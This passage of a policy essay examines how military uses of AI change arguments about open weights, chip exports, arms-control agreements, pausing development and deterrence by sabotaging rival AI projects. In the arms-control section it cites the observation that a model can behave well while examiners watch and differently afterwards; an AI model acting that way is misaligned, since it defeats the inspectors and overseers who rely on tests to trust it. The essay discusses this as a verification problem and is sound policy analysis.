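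Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry about military AI's effects on civilian science. Civilian and military AI are so similar that a government may treat ordinary research as a security matter and restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with. Officials who don't know how much a discovery would help an enemy may restrict it as a precaution. Military funding could also draw university laboratories into secret work, in some cases before students understand what they have joined.

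The paper's best evidence is the export controls on AI chips, which already exist. Most of the rest is a forecast, and the paper doesn't measure how many researchers have lost funding, partners or the freedom to publish. Still, a civilian risk assessment that ignored military uses would probably miss this pressure, because it comes from defence policy and affects people who never work on weapons.

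Data centres pose a more immediate problem. Under the law of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that nobody has clarified how this rule applies to shared computers, models or even researchers. A data centre that stores a hospital's records and runs an army's targeting software could be a lawful target, although an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to patients.

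They want governments to clarify these rules and to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from commanding soldiers. They also propose that universities and companies publish their own limits on military work, and that countries develop shared testing standards in a voluntary consortium. A consortium could update its standards faster than countries could amend a treaty, but the REAIM summits show that the most important countries can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever they like.

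### Do the exemptions leave a gap?

Defenders of the exemptions can argue that they made civilian rules possible. The best evidence is the UN resolution, which every member state let pass after the drafters tightened the exemption, though nobody can prove it would have failed otherwise. In the other two cases, the rule-makers already had limited power over defence. If they had insisted on covering armies, they might have delayed protection for job applicants and hospital patients without gaining any for people in war zones.

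The exemptions leave the law of war in force. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) says autonomous weapons "are not operating in a legal vacuum". Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use.

But the law of war lacks some of the AI Act's controls. Once the Act's postponed rules apply, a company will have to test and document a high-risk system before selling it, and a regulator will be able to fine it for failing to do so. The law of war mostly governs how a commander uses a system, and the commander's own side usually judges whether that use was lawful. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires many countries to review new weapons before using them, but no outside body checks the reviews. The law of war also sets no limit on how often a program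 like Maven may overlook an outdated record.

Critics say the exemptions leave a gap for dual-use systems. In Europe the gap is narrower on paper than this suggests, since the AI Act covers both the civilian model at the start of the example and the police at the end. But information can get lost in between. Suppose the ministry discovers that the model confuses people whose faces are partly covered, a flaw shared by civilian products built on it. The Act doesn't require the ministry to tell the company or a regulator, and the company may be unable to see for itself, as Anthropic was when the Pentagon used Claude. The flaw would then continue to harm civilians even though the ministry knew about it.

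The UN exemption is the hardest to defend. The reasons for keeping armies out of the AI Act concern who may regulate them, but the UN panel doesn't regulate anyone. Its reports only summarise existing research and don't prescribe policy, so leaving military AI out of them doesn't protect any country's control over its armed forces. It also leaves governments without a shared account of how military and civilian risks affect each other.

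The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. It could let the panel summarise published research on military AI without giving it access to classified information or authority over weapons. Some governments would probably still object, because even a summary of public evidence could embarrass an army whose software had selected the wrong targets.

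## How the choice changes recommended strategy

Analysts who leave armed forces out of a risk assessment can still recommend policies that affect them, and readers may not notice because, unlike legislators, analysts don't have to write the exemption down. Narayanan and Kapoor left out military uses but still told governments to choose resilience over nonproliferation, a policy that would affect armed forces too.

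### Resilience and nonproliferation

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A government that follows this approach expects shocks, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, and prepares to limit the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the preparations into four groups. Governments can protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. They can fund research and hire technical experts to build knowledge. They can also set up early warnings, require incident reports and encourage defenders to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think these first three groups make sense whatever AI turns out to be. They recommend the fourth, promoting competition through open-weight models, more cautiously because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to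 control. They want governments to be ready to change course on it.

Nonproliferation would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, which governments could watch more easily. But those companies would gain market power, and a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A measure against one set of risks can therefore worsen the other, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work. They also reject weighing the two sets by probability, since there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probabilities. They advise governments to prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if key assumptions prove wrong.

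Robustness is a sensible standard, but leaving out military uses makes it hard to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor check their policies against two futures, one in which AI stays a normal technology and one in which it becomes superintelligent. They don't check them against a future in which rival armies use ordinary AI, although this is the closest of the three to the present. They couldn't dismiss that future as speculative either, because they give nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk.

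### Open-weight models

If a risk assessment leaves out military uses, the decision whether to release a model's weights depends mainly on how much release would help criminals and defenders. Hospitals and small firms can run an open-weight model without relying on a supplier. Outside researchers can study it, and programmers can use it to find flaws in their own software. Criminals can download it too, but they still have to get past defences such as spam filters and controls on dangerous materials. If those defences are good, release looks like the better choice.

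If a model's weights are public, a foreign army can download it, adapt it to intelligence work and run it where no supplier can monitor it or cut off access. How much this matters depends on what the army could get otherwise. China can train its own leading models, so keeping American weights secret would delay it only a little. A poorer state might gain an ability it couldn't have paid for. A public release would benefit both Ukraine and North Korea, and a government couldn't limit it to one of them.

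*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes rich actors from poor ones. It recommends that governments protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and small pariah states, and it relies on other means against superpowers. It argues that open-weight models make it easier for the poorer actors to develop weapons of mass destruction or attack infrastructure.

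Military uses are also a reason to release model weights. The Pentagon complained about having to accept Anthropic's terms, and an army that runs an open-weight model wouldn't have to accept any supplier's terms. Its allies can inspect and adapt the same model. But the supplier loses the chance to object to how the army uses it, so people who worry more about their own army than a foreign one could see this as a reason to keep the weights closed.

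### Chip exports

If risk assessment leaves out military uses, export controls on AI chips look like a poor policy. They keep useful hardware from foreign hospitals and universities and reduce manufacturers' sales. They also prevent few accidents at home, since most accidents with civilian AI hurt the country that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that hardware gets cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so the controls would have to keep getting stricter.

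The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. An assessment without military uses includes the drawbacks of these controls but leaves out their intended benefit, so it is not a sound basis for rejecting them.

But including military uses in risk assessment doesn't prove that the controls work. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy rests on a mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. Ukraine uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Ukraine's models run on Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200 chip at the centre of the export dispute. Gupta and Reddie also mention Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radar and missile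 components on American and allied destroyers.

A rough calculation shows that such systems fall far below any plausible limit on training compute. Suppose a drone's recognition software needs 100 billion operations to process one image, and its developers train it on 100,000 images, going through the full set 300 times. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as ordinary use, so the total is about 10¹⁹ operations. The general reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order was ten million times as high.

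Gupta and Reddie think that the focus on computing power also makes the controls politically fragile. The government never defined the weaponisation it wanted to prevent, so it had no way to judge whether relaxing a control would be dangerous. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended the controls to more countries and to the weights of some models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the extension, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

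They propose a definition based on effects. An AI system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to injure people, damage computer networks, spread dangerous propaganda or gain an asymmetric advantage over an enemy. It would also count if it could do any of these things, whatever its developer intended, or made them much easier for someone else to do. A model that monitors crops wouldn't count if an army had to retrain it heavily to find tanks. Officials would test systems on tasks such as recognising targets in poor images or writing working attacks on software, and adjust the export thresholds to fit the results.

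This would measure danger more directly, but a foreign army won't submit its secret models for testing. The definition is also very wide, since even software that organises supplies could give an army an asymmetric advantage. Chip controls are weakest against small drones, but an army that wants thousands of officers to use a large language model at once, or a cyber unit that wants to search millions of lines of code, needs many advanced chips. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power matters and object only to treating it as a measure of weaponisation.

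A government that counts military uses therefore has to decide which ones worry it. The controls may slow the spread of systems like Maven but have almost no effect on drones that find their own targets. They may also convince China it must catch up quickly, which would increase the pressure to cut back on safety.

### National rules or an international agreement

National rules for civilian AI can achieve a lot without an international agreement, because most accidents hurt the country that allowed them. Differences between countries' rules can even be useful, because each country can see how the others' rules turn out.

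A country that restricts its army's use of AI may become weaker if its rivals don't do the same. In the worked game with high stakes, the careful side did badly against a hasty one, and neither could trust the other's promise alone. Military uses therefore strengthen the case for an agreement, but they also make one harder to reach, because each side needs to check how its rival is using technology that the rival wants to keep secret.

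*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses a 1987 missile treaty to explain why limits on military AI are hard to verify. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. A model can behave well while examiners watch and differently afterwards, and researchers can't yet read its internal workings well enough to convince a suspicious rival.

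Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to develop such instruments together with arms control experts. They suggest, for example, limiting computing power for military AI only. They reason that general limits might hold back innovation and concentrate power, and that computing power may be a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI as a whole. They present this as a hypothesis and call for experiments.

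*The LLM Mirage* provides evidence against the hypothesis for weapons that recognise targets, where very small models are already useful. The hypothesis might still hold for software that plans whole campaigns. A limit on military AI alone would have another weakness, because a company could train a large model for civilians and later sell it to an army, which is much how the Pentagon obtained Claude.

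Fujimoto and Benz take the usual objections to arms control seriously. Inspections can show an enemy where a country is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because the same laboratories do civilian and military research. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz rightly reply that these obstacles make the risks of military AI more urgent, but that doesn't make the obstacles easier to overcome.

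They also concede that it may be too early for binding limits and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. During the Cold War, such measures reduced risk through openness and cooperation rather than by restricting weapons. For example, two countries could tell each other how they test targeting software. Each would have to take the other's word for much of it, but neither would give up much if the talks failed.

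### Whether to slow development

Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to slow the development of AI, because they expect most of the harm to come from how people deploy it. People who fear losing control of a superintelligent system will disagree, even if they consider only civilian companies. Including military uses gives both sides new arguments. Slowing down would leave more time to test weapons, but a country that slows down alone may face a stronger enemy.

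*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that everybody stop together. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The plan therefore starts with an agreement between the United States and China, which would then bring in or pressure everyone else.

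The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies have already exceeded the limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

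Sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small groups could therefore cross the lower threshold without being noticed, but they would struggle to cross the upper one. Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations would be enough to do what takes 10²⁴ today. They therefore also want to ban some research, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

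They consider resilience but reject it as insufficient. Some new weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. For example, AI might be able to break into power stations' computer systems before anyone has used it to repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such tools to help defenders more than attackers. Both views could be right, but for different years.

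The agreement would affect armed forces less than its size suggests. Its limits depend on the scale of training, so they would stop an army from getting a much more powerful general model. But the army could keep using today's models to rank targets, and the 16 chips that anyone may own could in principle train the drone software from the earlier example in about ten minutes. Governments could therefore halt the race to superintelligence without restricting most current weaponisation of AI.

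Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. An analyst who considers only civilian uses would count this as lost income, while a defence minister might think it leaves the country less protected. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they think superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

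Hendrycks and colleagues share the fear of superintelligence but don't believe that voluntary pauses by industry can stop the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain states instead. If a state trying to build superintelligence first loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects this may not start.

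They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. To keep relations stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

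The argument depends on military uses throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that superintelligence might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", it could defeat other states by, for example, disabling their infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent retaliation, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile. Someone who left out military uses would see no reason to threaten a company for training a large model.

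Whether the threat is credible depends on several things that a rival would have to estimate. Let p be the probability that the project would bring dominance, q the probability that sabotage would prevent this, and L the harm of being dominated. Let w be the probability that sabotage leads to war and D the harm of that war. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

p × q × L > w × D

With invented values of p = 0.5, q = 0.5, L = 40, w = 0.05 and D = 100, the left side is 10 and the right side is 5, so the rival would act. If p is 0.1, the left side falls to 2 and the rival would not act. Deterrence therefore works only if the rival believes that superintelligence is likely. For someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence, p is close to zero, and a policy of threatening data centres adds a risk of war for no benefit.

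Estimating p is harder than it was with nuclear missiles, because a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary commercial one, while a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. A state may bomb a harmless project if it acts on weak signs, or act too late if it waits for certainty. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developers have copies of the model elsewhere, which lowers q.

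The plan's third part may undermine the first. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to compete by adopting AI-enabled weapons, carefully bringing AI into command systems and making chips at home. Each step can be defensive, but a rival might see them together as the bid for dominance that it has promised to sabotage. Katzke and Futerman also expected rivals to attack such a project, and they concluded that both sides would do better to agree not to build superintelligence.

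The table shows how military uses change the arguments in all four decisions. In none of them do they settle the matter.

| Decision | Without military uses | With military uses |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model's weights? | Yes, if defences against criminals are good | Strengthens poorer armies, friendly and hostile; matters less for rich ones |
| Restrict chip exports? | Probably not, since the cost is high and few accidents are prevented | May slow large military systems, but barely affects small drones and may provoke a rival |
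| Seek an international agreement? | Useful, but national rules do most of the work | More valuable, but harder to verify |
| Slow development? | Depends mainly on the fear of losing control | Stronger case for stopping together, weaker case for stopping alone |

### The beliefs behind the proposals

Nearly all the proposals in this debate take armed forces into account, but they still conflict. Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could, and compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. If a lead brings only a small or brief advantage, threatening to bomb data centres is grossly disproportionate. Gupta and Reddie expect the advantage to come from cheap systems that destroy expensive ones. On that view, the country with the best language model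 could still lose its aircraft carriers to a country with good drones.

People also disagree about whether rivals can check each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. Fujimoto and Benz are pessimistic because nobody can verify how a model will behave. These views are compatible, since inspectors may be able to enforce a limit on the size of training runs long before they can enforce a ban on reckless targeting software.

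Verification would help only if rivals were already willing to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint from states that fear sabotage. Scher and colleagues expect it from leaders who understand the danger of extinction, although they acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development. Fujimoto and Benz point to the Cold War, when two hostile superpowers signed several treaties because each thought the treaties would make it safer. But both had already built the weapons and knew what they could do, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about superintelligence.

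The remaining disagreement is about whose armed forces people trust. Hendrycks and colleagues want the "broader Western world" to stay at the forefront of AI. Someone who regards the US military as a protector will probably agree, but someone in Iran who remembers the school in Minab probably won't, even if both accept the same facts about the technology. Gupta and Reddie add that people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America already live with imported surveillance tools that don't need a frontier model, so controls designed in Washington do little for their security.

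Countries can agree on something without fully trusting each other. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country could insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons, because an enemy's machines might make worse decisions than its officers. Americans had good reason to want a Soviet officer in charge instead of a computer in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm instead of following procedure. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

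Two people who both worry about military AI can favour opposite strategies, depending on whether they expect a lead in AI to be decisive and whether they think a treaty could be verified. Someone who believes both has reason to want a treaty. Someone who expects a decisive lead but doubts verification would find deterrence or a race more attractive. Someone who doubts that any lead would be decisive can support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme and add specific rules for targeting systems.

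### What is known about why experts disagree

Few studies have examined why experts disagree about AI risk. The most detailed, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting events. The other 11 were experts worried about AI. The participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

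Hardly anybody changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They differed more on how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

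None of the short titles of the 37 forecasting questions mentions armed forces using AI. The closest question was whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would officially be at war with each other for at least a year by 2030. For the worried group, this was the second most informative of the questions that would be answered by 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 40 per cent if such a war happened and about 19 per cent if it didn't. The sceptics' estimates were 0.20 and 0.12 per cent.

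The sceptics' second most informative question was whether top forecasters in 2030 would be more than 90 per cent sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.75 per cent if the answer was yes and 0.19 per cent if it was no. The worried group's median was 25 per cent either way.

These results suggest that war and weapons matter to both groups in different ways, but they don't show that military AI divides the groups. The war question doesn't mention AI, and participants spent about ten minutes on it. They may have thought that a war would make companies careless, or that a world at war would be worse at solving problems. The study also had only 22 participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues chose because they disagreed.

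The definition of catastrophe also limits the results, because it covered only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A war that killed 300 million people wouldn't have counted unless it led to such a collapse. Someone who thinks military AI will mostly make ordinary wars more frequent or more deadly could therefore have given the same answer as someone who thinks it is harmless.

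The joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team comes closer to the subject because it says today's AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons on its own. The two teams agreed on this despite very different forecasts, probably because they only had to believe that current systems are unreliable. Their agreement doesn't settle whether a government should release a model's weights, sell chips or sign a treaty.

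In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on how to prepare for AI that transforms society. They argue that people will enjoy its benefits only if they can live alongside AI without losing meaningful control over their lives, and that before countries can build the institutions for this, they need a security system that keeps relations between rivals reasonably stable. If they are right, even analysts who care only about civilian benefits can't put off the military question for long.

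A better test of how much the scope matters would be to ask the same experts to recommend policies twice, first assuming that no army uses AI and then without that assumption. If their advice on open weights or chip exports stayed the same, the disagreement would have to come from something else, such as their forecasts of how fast AI will improve.
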